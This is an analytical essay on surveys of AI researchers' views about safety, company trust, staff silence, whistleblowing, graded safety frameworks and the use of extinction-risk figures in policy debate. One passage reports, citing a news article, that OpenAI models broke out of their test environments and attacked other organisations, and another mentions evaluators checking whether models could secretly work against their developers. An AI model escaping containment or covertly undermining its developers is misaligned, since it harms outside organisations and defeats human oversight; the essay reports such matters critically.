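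Researchers can also want more safety research without wanting companies to slow down. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% of those who answered a question about the pace of progress wanted it to be slower over the next five years, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted it to be faster. AI Impacts gave this question to a random subset, so the shares should hold roughly for the whole sample. If 70% wanted more safety research and 65% did not want slower progress, at least 35% held both views (70 + 65 − 100), which is at least half of those who wanted more safety research. These researchers may think that more safety research makes fast progress acceptable.

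In 2024, the UCL researchers asked about speed with a more extreme statement, that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% agreed and four in ten disagreed. The two surveys are consistent, because a respondent can disagree with that statement without wanting a slowdown.

### From "society should" to "companies don't"

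The conclusion that researchers think companies give safety too little priority needs several premises, and the survey supports only one of them:

1. Society gives AI safety research too little priority.
2. Companies are responsible for at least part of the shortfall.
3. A company that gives too little priority to safety research also gives too little to safety when it builds and releases products.

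In 2023, 70% of respondents accepted the premise about society. As an account of what these researchers think, it is fairly solid.

Nobody asked the researchers whether companies were responsible for the shortfall. The examples in the question may have drawn their attention away from companies, since universities and policy institutes can do research on policy, long-term risks and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended).

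The premise about products fails even for respondents who had companies in mind, because a company's research is separate from its conduct. A company that published excellent work on interpretability but released a model before its testers had finished would do well on a question about research and badly on one about release decisions. Another company could publish nothing and still test every model thoroughly.

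If, for illustration, 70% of researchers accept the premise about society, 70% of those also blame companies, and 70% of those would extend the criticism from research to products, only 34% would accept the full argument (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Other researchers could reach the same conclusion for different reasons, such as thinking that society funds enough safety research but companies ignore the results. The share of researchers who think companies neglect safety could therefore be higher or lower than 70%.

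Accepting the whole argument would not have meant saying that companies fail to put safety first. A company might put safety ahead of profit and still do too little because its staff don't know how to do more, or it might put revenue first and still spend enough on safety.

Of the four main surveys, only the 2019 one asked the same people both how much they trusted companies and how much priority safety should get. Zhang and colleagues could therefore check whether respondents who wanted more safety work also trusted companies less. If the two answers were closely linked, answers about priority would be some evidence of how researchers view companies. Outsiders cannot check this because the individual answers are not public.

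A future ESPAI round could compare researchers' views of companies and society more directly by asking half of its respondents how much priority *society* should give safety research and the other half how much *the companies that train the most capable models* should give it. With about 650 people in each half, a difference of more than 5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If 85% wanted more priority from companies and 70% wanted more from society, this would show that researchers see companies as a particular problem.

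### Industry's influence and duties in the UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues report that a majority of respondents agreed that industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, but they show the exact split only in a chart. Anyone who cites the result should include the percentage from the chart, because people's tendency to agree with survey statements could explain a narrow majority but probably not a very large one.

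The UCL team has also described this result in different words. O'Donovan and colleagues write in the paper that a majority were concerned about priorities "being controlled by industry". The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation writes in its summary of the full report that researchers are concerned about who sets research agendas. Control is a stronger claim than too big a role, because a respondent could agree that industry has too big a role and still think that governments and universities have plenty of say.

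Before the UCL survey, specialists in natural language processing had judged a similar statement about private firms in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323, about 5%. Comparing the two surveys would not reveal a trend, because the Metasurvey covered only one branch of AI and respondents may think of different companies when they read "private firms" than when they read "the technology industry".

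Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that creators of AI systems should bear responsibility for the effects those systems have in practice. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised by how many agreed, and read this as a desire among researchers to take responsibility. Some respondents probably meant themselves, but others may have meant executives, or companies as legal entities that can be sued. Because the statement is about how things should be, respondents could also agree with it whether they thought companies already answer for the harm they cause or escape all blame.

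The questions about training data did name AI companies. About one in four respondents thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some restriction, either explicit permission from creators or a way for them to opt out. These answers are better evidence of what researchers think of companies' ethics than the priority question is of what they think of companies' safety work, because they concern a specific practice that outsiders can partly observe. Respondents who would require explicit permission evidently disapprove of any company that trains on public material without asking, while those who would accept an opt-out might be satisfied with a company that offers one.

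Researchers in industry and academia gave similar answers. In industry, 43% of researchers chose explicit permission, compared with 47% of those in academic roles, and O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant variation between the sectors. In the Pew survey, by contrast, company staff were far more confident in companies than university staff were. The samples differ, but the questions may also help explain the difference, because an engineer asked about a specific practice can disapprove of it without judging her employer as a whole.

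The UCL team found some differences between sectors. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. When asked for their greatest worry, they were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named the environment.

The mix of men and women affects results on ethics in a similar way. Bias was the greatest worry for 8% of women and 4% of men, but 81% of respondents were men, so the overall figure was 4.5%. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 6%. Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women agreed more strongly than men.

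### Why "one thing" cannot count worries

Some answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about companies. O'Donovan and colleagues placed these answers mainly in four of their categories.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
| Profit-driven | 3.2% | Development for commercial goals over the public interest |
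| Irresponsibility | 3.0% | Developers or users who avoid responsibility |
| Tech companies | 2.1% | Criticism of large technology companies' control and behaviour |

These shares add up to 12.2%, but one answer could fall into as many as three categories. The four company categories together therefore cover between 4.1% of answers (if each was in three of them) and 12.2% (if none was in more than one). The figure is probably near the top of that range, because four other categories (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) overlapped only slightly. Their shares add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. If the company categories overlap as little, they cover about 11% of answers.

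Some of that 11% is not about companies, since the few dominant actors could be governments and the irresponsible people could be users. Other complaints about companies are in different categories. A respondent who worries about mass unemployment may blame employers' greed, but her answer won't show that if she writes only "job losses".

Whatever the right total is, it counts only people who put such a worry *first*. If a share *h* of researchers hold a worry and a share *t* of those rank it above all others, the share who name it is

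*h* × *t*.

The open question measures only the share of researchers who both hold the worry and put it first. A result of 2% could mean that 2% of researchers hold the worry and all of them put it first, or that 40% hold it and one in twenty of those puts it first.

The UCL survey shows how large the gap can be, because respondents could also tick any number of harms on a list. The categories in the table match only roughly.

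| Worry | Ticked on the list | Named as the one greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Cybercrime | 59% | 1.2% (security) and 0.9% (fraud) |

The list figures come from Tech Brew. Nearly nine times as many people ticked misinformation on the list as named it in the open question, so *t* was about 11%. If *t* were the same for technology companies, a result of 2.1% would mean that about 19% of researchers worry about them. There is no reason to expect the same ratio, and the true share could be much higher or lower. Misinformation was one of the most popular answers to the open question, and *t* may be smaller for a less popular worry.

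The same reasoning applies to the 3.4% of answers about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. The headline of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* continues "Our survey suggests not", but the survey's open-ended question cannot establish that. In ESPAI's 2023 round, more than 30% of respondents thought that the scenario of a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The questions and samples differed, but these results make it hard to believe that only about 3% of researchers are concerned.

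The share of answers about existential risk also depends on which categories are counted. Answers about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) are close to existential risk, and including them gives a total of between 4% and about 10%. Counting the broadest set of answers about companies and the narrowest about extinction, or the reverse, can make either worry look several times more common than the other.

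Changes over time would be even harder to interpret. For example, 30 of 100 researchers might worry most about misinformation and second most about technology companies, while 2 others worry most about companies. If a new tool made false content easy to detect, the 30 might name companies as their top worry in the next survey. The share naming companies would then rise from 2% to 32%, even though no researcher's opinion of any company had worsened.

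The answers to the open question are still good evidence of which worries researchers put first and how varied those worries are. No category covered more than 11% of answers, so a policymaker who dealt with the most common one would address the main worry of only about a tenth of researchers. To find out how many researchers worry about companies' priorities, a survey should ask everyone to rate that worry and several others on a scale before asking which one worries them most. The two questions together would measure both *h* and *t*.

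## Checking the answers against evidence from inside companies

Most researchers who answer questions about AI companies have never worked for the companies they judge. Their opinions may also be out of date, because a firm may have improved its testing or become less careful since it earned its reputation. Checking their answers requires evidence from company staff or records of what the companies did.

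Internal emails are sometimes the best evidence. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes messages from two employees who worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

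The executives were choosing between safety work and a release date, a choice the main surveys never asked about. But a few emails can't show how a company usually decides, because employees have little reason to show reporters emails in which an executive agreed to a delay. Finding out how a company usually decides requires asking many employees and making it safe for them to answer.

### Staff who keep quiet

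In a Movchan Agency survey reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing their shares in the company.

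The article's headline says that these workers "stay quiet on safety", but their concerns could have been about safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who said nothing while a manager exaggerated a product's accuracy counts the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. The 28% who had kept quiet only once may have done so in a single meeting during a long career. The other 18% may include people who never had a concern, as well as people who always spoke up.

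Even a perfect version of this figure would measure employees' fear of their managers, not the company's priorities. A company might put safety first and still have employees who are afraid of their managers, though it would probably learn about problems later than it should.

How reliable the 82% is depends on how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. With 100 respondents, the margin of error would be between 7 and 8 points. Recruitment could matter much more, since an invitation that mentions speaking up at work will attract people who have experiences of it to report. The agency also published the survey on its own blog, where a striking result attracts more readers.

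A survey can also benefit from who runs it. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, introduces a group that surveyed staff at leading AI developers about what stops them from reporting problems. The group exists to support these staff, so nervous employees may trust it more than they would trust a pollster. But employees with nothing to report have less reason to reply.

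### Testimonies and open letters

In September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade filmed 22 people, whom it found through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that most of those who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It also broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, saying both companies were gambling with people's lives.

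The three companies employ thousands of people, so Palisade could have found 12 worried employees even if 99% of their colleagues weren't worried. The videos therefore can't show how common such views are.

Some of the speakers' estimates can be compared with those of a wider sample of researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or a similarly severe outcome in its December 2024 round of ESPAI, but did not publish the results until September 2026. Among 1,489 respondents, the median was 10% and the mean 18%. Nanda's minimum therefore matches the median, while Irving's estimate is far above it.

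The speakers' reasons are useful regardless of how representative the sample is. Irving argues that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate with each other before slowing down, and that any of them could simply stop. A reader can assess that argument without knowing how many of his colleagues share it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. The only speaker from Anthropic is a former employee, so the series is a poor basis for comparing the three companies.

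Legal agreements can keep critics out of any collection of testimonies. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising not to criticise it and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had removed it from recent exit papers.

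Several current OpenAI employees supported the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). The group behind the letter included nine current and former OpenAI employees, who said the company was prioritizing profits and growth. Their claim nearly answers whether OpenAI puts safety first, but it comes from people who came together because they were worried.

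Staff who volunteer their views because they have a cause make company staff as a whole look more critical than they are, while fear and confidentiality agreements make staff look less critical than they are. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

Reports that summarise staff opinion without numbers are even harder to use. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, Perrigo (2024) quoted the co-author of a US government-commissioned report, who called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". A reader cannot tell whether most employees were worried or a few were extremely worried.

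In 2023, Ali, Christin and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, an interview study of people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to quantify their work in the ways companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. But people hired to promote ethics see most clearly when a company resists it, and colleagues on other teams might describe the same launches differently.

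### Anonymous interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The team kept all of them anonymous and let them review their quotes before publication.

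Even with anonymity, who took part remained a problem. Of the 182 people the team invited, 25 (14%) agreed, about the same rate as in the large surveys. The team found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, which can easily limit a sample to one circle of friends. To counter this, it asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

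The interviews were about AI systems that could take over AI research. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. The conflict between commercial incentives and safety came up in three interviews, but the interviewers did not set out to ask everyone about it, so the share of participants who see such a conflict could be higher than 12%.

All seven researchers at leading companies described regular internal discussions of these scenarios. One said the company's leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. This seems to conflict with the Movchan result, but both could be true. An engineer may talk freely about a future danger to humanity but keep quiet about a flaw in next month's release, because only the flaw could delay a colleague's work.

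Seven people are also too few to rule out a sizeable minority with a different experience, even in a random sample, which this was not. If only 65% of all researchers at these companies took part in such discussions, the chance that seven picked at random would all have taken part is 0.65⁷, or about 5%.

Field and colleagues also found that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. If those 17 are right, outside researchers will have less evidence for judging companies, and surveys of staff will become more important.

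### Designs that protect staff

An anonymous panel asks the same employees questions every few months. One organisation could check where each person works and issue a random code, while a second collects the answers and sees only the codes. Neither could link an answer to a name without the other's help. Organisers should invite staff at random from the widest list they can build, and describe the panel as a survey of working life in AI, so that joining does not mark anyone as a critic. People who leave their company should stay on the panel, since they may have the most to say.

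Some employees will not trust any promise of anonymity. A *list experiment* lets them report something sensitive without stating it directly. Suppose that 1,000 company employees take part and the organisers randomly divide them into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements about the past 12 months:

- I worked mainly from home.
- I moved to another team.
- I gave a talk at a conference.
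- I interviewed a job applicant.

The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "I saw my company release a model before finishing the planned safety tests." Everyone reports how many statements are true, but not which ones. The table shows invented results.

| Number of true statements | Group with four statements | Group with five statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 people | 23 people |
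| 1 | 138 | 102 |
| 2 | 192 | 172 |
| 3 | 112 | 141 |
| 4 | 23 | 54 |
| 5 | – | 8 |
| Average | 1.90 | 2.25 |

Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. The averages differ by 2.25 − 1.90 = 0.35, so the sensitive statement is true of an estimated 35% of people.

This protection makes the result much less precise. The margin of error for the difference is

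1.96 × √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂),

where *v* is the variance of the counts in each group and *n* is the number of people in it. Here the variances are 0.95 and 1.18, so the margin is about 13 points and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. Getting the list experiment's margin down to 5 points would take about 6,600 employees, more than most organisers could hope to recruit.

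The organisers could also ask a third group of 500 the sensitive question directly. If 20% of them said yes, the 15-point gap between the two methods would suggest that many people hide what they saw. The margin of error for that gap is a little over 13 points, so the gap would be only slightly larger than chance could plausibly explain.

The eight people who answered "5" have revealed that the sensitive statement is true for them, since all five statements must be. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. The method also assumes that people count honestly, but a very frightened employee might still report a lower total. The 35% is a share of staff and can't be read as a share of releases, because hundreds of people may have seen the same rushed launch.

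### Would researchers really resign?

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, what they would do if their own organisation decided to do such work. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Among opponents alone, the share who would resign or threaten to was 42%, which implies that about 74% of respondents opposed the work (31 ÷ 0.42).

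The 31% combines people who said they would resign with people who said they would threaten to, which is much easier, so it is not a forecast of how many would leave. Each respondent also saw only two of three military uses of AI, so at most about 350 people were asked about weapons, and the margin of error is about 5 points. Most of them were academics, who had to imagine that their university had started to build weapons.

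Google's Project Maven contract is the best-known real case, although it came before the survey. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, which shows that many staff will act together when doing so requires little sacrifice. Because Google backed down, the protest doesn't show how many would have given up their jobs.

Google's removal of its pledge on weapons in 2025 is not a clean test either, because dropping a promise is different from deciding to build a lethal autonomous weapon. A respondent who stayed at Google afterwards did not necessarily act against her survey answer. A proper test would follow the 2019 respondents whose employers later took on such work, and record who objected and who left.

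Later resignations over safety show that some people act on their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would build artificial general intelligence responsibly. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. But a list of well-known departures doesn't show what share of researchers resigned. If 31% of 1,000 researchers at a company resigned, 310 would leave, far more than the handful who have resigned publicly. Others may have left quietly, or threatened to leave and got what they wanted.

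The contrast is sharper for speaking up inside a company. In 2019, a majority of those who opposed weapons work said they would tell a superior who was involved in the decision, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. In the Movchan survey, 82% had kept quiet about a concern at least once. The topics and samples differ, and someone who speaks up about weapons may not report a faulty test. Still, the difference is a good reason to ask staff what they did the last time they had a concern rather than what they would do.

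A low number of resignations would not prove that staff trust their employer. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies change their behaviour partly because they fear losing staff. If so, the threat of resignation can work without anyone leaving. Wiblin wants more people to put pressure on companies, so he has a reason to emphasise the times it has worked, but his argument is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce.

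Resignations also change the results of later surveys. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers lack confidence in it and 10 of those 40 leave. The share lacking confidence falls from 40% to 33% (30 of 90), even though nobody has changed their mind. Departures like these could explain part of the gap between academic and company experts in the Pew survey.

### Grading companies' written commitments

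Outside assessors can examine companies without relying on what staff are willing to say. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

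The table also shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The governance scores are the most relevant to whether safety comes first, because they cover who can overrule a commercial decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so a company could keep developing without breaking its commitment. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

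These grades measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A careful company with a vague document could therefore get a lower grade than a careless one that had improved only its wording. California law may also encourage companies to make vaguer and smaller promises, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

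The low grades fit the low confidence that researchers reported to Pew, but this is only weak confirmation. The grading standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Researchers may also have formed their opinions from the same public documents, so the two results may not be independent. The 12 companies also include non-US firms, while Pew asked only about US companies.

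It would be better to compare rankings of individual companies. The 2019 ratings can't be used for this because they didn't include Anthropic or Cohere. A new survey could ask researchers how much they trust each of the 12 graded companies. If researchers trusted a company with a weak framework more than one with a strong framework, the organisers could ask whether they knew something the frameworks left out or hadn't read them.

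Robinson, who wrote safety reports for a living, argues that the problem at OpenAI lies deeper than particular rules, in the company's culture. If he is right, documents alone are not enough to assess the company. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks, with 33 indicators in six areas, but judging culture requires access to employees.

Some assessors now have part of that access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and one of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice. This work covers the models and the safeguards around them, but not whether managers put release dates ahead of safety.

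The agreement also limits what the team can publish, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee told the team that managers had cut a test short, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited the conclusions.

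## Using the results in policy debate

Campaigners for stricter rules on AI often cite researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction. Tegmark (2023) wrote in TIME, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Max Tegmark is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, giving a similar figure for extinction "from our inability to control AI".

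If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book against building superintelligence, uses the same survey. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The book's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their colleague Aaron Scher gave a more recent figure in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster. He put the median view among researchers at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

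Other writers have used the surveys to calm fears of extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation suggested in an article's headline that AI researchers are not concerned about it. Gizmodo took a middle position in its coverage of ESPAI's 2023 round, describing researchers' overwhelming feeling as uncertainty.

| Claim | Result behind it | How well the result supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
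| Tegmark: half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction | ESPAI 2022: 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome | Partly: the result describes only those who answered, and covers more than extinction |
| Harris: half give at least 10% to extinction from failure to control AI | ESPAI 2022: a median of 10% on a question about this | Fairly well, but only for the random subset who saw that question |
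| If Anyone Builds It: 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, so concern is widespread | The same result that Tegmark used | Well, although the website calls the respondents "attendees" of conferences when they were authors |
| Scher: the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone | ESPAI, December 2024: a median of 10% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome | The number is right, but people could survive some of the outcomes it covers |
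| Gizmodo: about 68% think good outcomes are more likely than bad | ESPAI 2023 | Well, for those who answered |
| UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation: researchers are not concerned about the existential threat | UCL survey: about 3% of answers named it as the greatest worry | Poorly, because people can be concerned about something that is not their greatest worry |

None of these six examples cites a result about trust in companies. Extinction estimates may be easier to use, since "10%" needs less explanation than "not too much confidence". But six examples from campaigns, universities and the press can't show what legislators cite. To find out, someone would have to search hearing transcripts, bill analyses and consultation responses for references to all four surveys and count how often each result is mentioned.

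### Tegmark and the missing response rate

Tegmark's figure comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors and received 738 responses, a 17% response rate that Tegmark did not mention. When he repeated the claim, he wrote of "half of all AI researchers", but at most 354 people (48% of 738) had given an answer of 10% or more.

Tegmark also misstated what the respondents had answered. AI Impacts told them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who put 10% on that outcome might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who doubts that such machines will ever exist might give extinction a much lower probability without the assumption. Tegmark also left out that the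 median answer was 5% and that a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

Harris was closer to the wording of an actual question. AI Impacts asked some respondents about the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10%, so at least half of this group gave 10% or more. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. The two medians are inconsistent, because an outcome cannot be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could come from random differences between the two groups, or from people's tendency to find a more detailed story more believable. Campaigners and sceptics can each cite the question whose result better suits their case.

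Scher's median of 10% is twice the 5% from 2022, but the change in opinion behind it may be small. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. In 2022, the median was 5% even though 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. If 51% had done so, the median would have been at least 10%.

Of the researchers invited, 17% answered, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 8% to 91%, so the survey can't establish that "half of AI researchers" hold this view. But Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on the share being half. If only 20% of the non-respondents would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would still be about a quarter, and it would be alarming enough if a quarter of astronomers gave an asteroid a 10%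 chance of wiping out humanity.

Later results also help him. In ESPAI's much larger 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts adds that at least 95% of respondents that year answered a version of both types of question that mentioned extinction. Few people answered each individual wording because the wordings were randomly assigned, not because people refused to answer.

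Tegmark's comparison with astronomers is a weaker part of his case. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and their estimates would converge as they observed it for longer. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation, and their answers differ enormously. Katja Grace herself thinks that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Tegmark wanted more than analysis, and his institute had proposed a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. To support a pause with the survey, he also needed to show that it would make AI safer, and nobody had asked the respondents whether it would.

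### The UCL result and present harms

The UCL article opens with the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is partly a reply to the book. Its author, Ananya Karanam, sorted most of the survey's open answers by hand. She calls the results "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. Only 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry, and it was not among the top ten worries. Like Tegmark, she writes about "researchers" without giving the survey's response rate, which was much lower than ESPAI's.

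Karanam wants a public conversation that starts from people's everyday uses of AI. Some critics of ESPAI go further and say, according to Scientific American, that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from researching and regulating risks that AI already poses, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

There is a good case for using the UCL result in this way. Governments cannot deal with every problem at once, so knowing researchers' top concerns may help them more than a long list that includes minor worries. The open question also did not suggest an answer, whereas ESPAI's questions mentioned extinction. The UCL team wanted to hear from ordinary researchers, whose wide range of views is currently "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", according to its paper, as quoted by Tech Brew. Karanam is also fairly careful in the article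 itself, writing that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

Her headline is harder to defend, since a question that allows one worry cannot show how many people are concerned about any other. The figures also give less support to the critics' priorities than they may expect. If 3.4% is too few to justify attention to extinction, the same standard would rule out several present harms:

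| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Training data | 1.1% |

Of the harms the critics mention, only the effect on jobs was a much more common concern than existential risk. Few people would conclude from this that governments should ignore privacy, because a government also has to consider how bad a harm would be, how likely it is and whether a law could prevent it. Those who worry about extinction can make the same argument.

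Tegmark answers the charge that discussing extinction is a distraction by saying he also supports more attention to bias, job losses and other present harms. He compares refusing to discuss extinction because of these harms to refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it distracts from climate change. His argument holds as long as the two subjects do not compete for the same time and money. A legislature that passes one AI bill a year may have to choose between them, although some rules would help with both. For example, if companies had to publish their safety test results, outsiders could check for biased decisions as well as dangerous abilities.

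A company lobbying against rules on how it trains models could quote the UCL survey. Karanam notes that nearly a quarter of answers were about how people use AI once it has left the laboratory, such as malicious or careless use, and that this focus fits recent calls from "techno-optimists" to regulate the use of AI and not its development. But worrying most about misuse is no reason to excuse the developer, and two thirds of the UCL respondents also agreed that the creators of AI systems should bear responsibility for the effects in practice.

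### Judging a headline about 103 researchers

In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, the same people answered both kinds of question. According to Playtech, 37.9% named deliberate misuse by humans as the largest risk of the next ten years, and only 20.4% named AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Yet Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. The kind of result that Tegmark cites and the kind that Karanam cites therefore both held, at least in this small group.

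Journalists wrote different headlines about the survey. Alliancy's headline was that researchers mainly fear how people use AI, while Playtech's was that almost 40% want to slow its development. Sandle chose "AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk", and wrote in the article that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

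The figure of more than half combines two answers in Playtech's results, 39.2% for slowing development and 15.7% for suspending it temporarily, which total 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages fit 102 answers, with 40 for slowing down, 16 for a suspension and 26 for the current pace. "Stopping" is a little too strong a word for a temporary suspension.

With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random. If five of the 56 people had answered differently, the majority would have disappeared.

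The respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy explains how Cybernews found them or how many people it invited. About one in five replied if Cybernews invited 500 people, but only one in a hundred if it invited 10,000, in which case the few who replied may have had unusually strong opinions. An open link on social media would be worse, because nobody could calculate a response rate.

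Neither report names a funder. Cybernews is a news site that covers online security, so it presumably paid for the survey itself and gains publicity from a striking result. That is a reason to ask for the full questionnaire, in case the site left out duller results, though it does not make the answers wrong.

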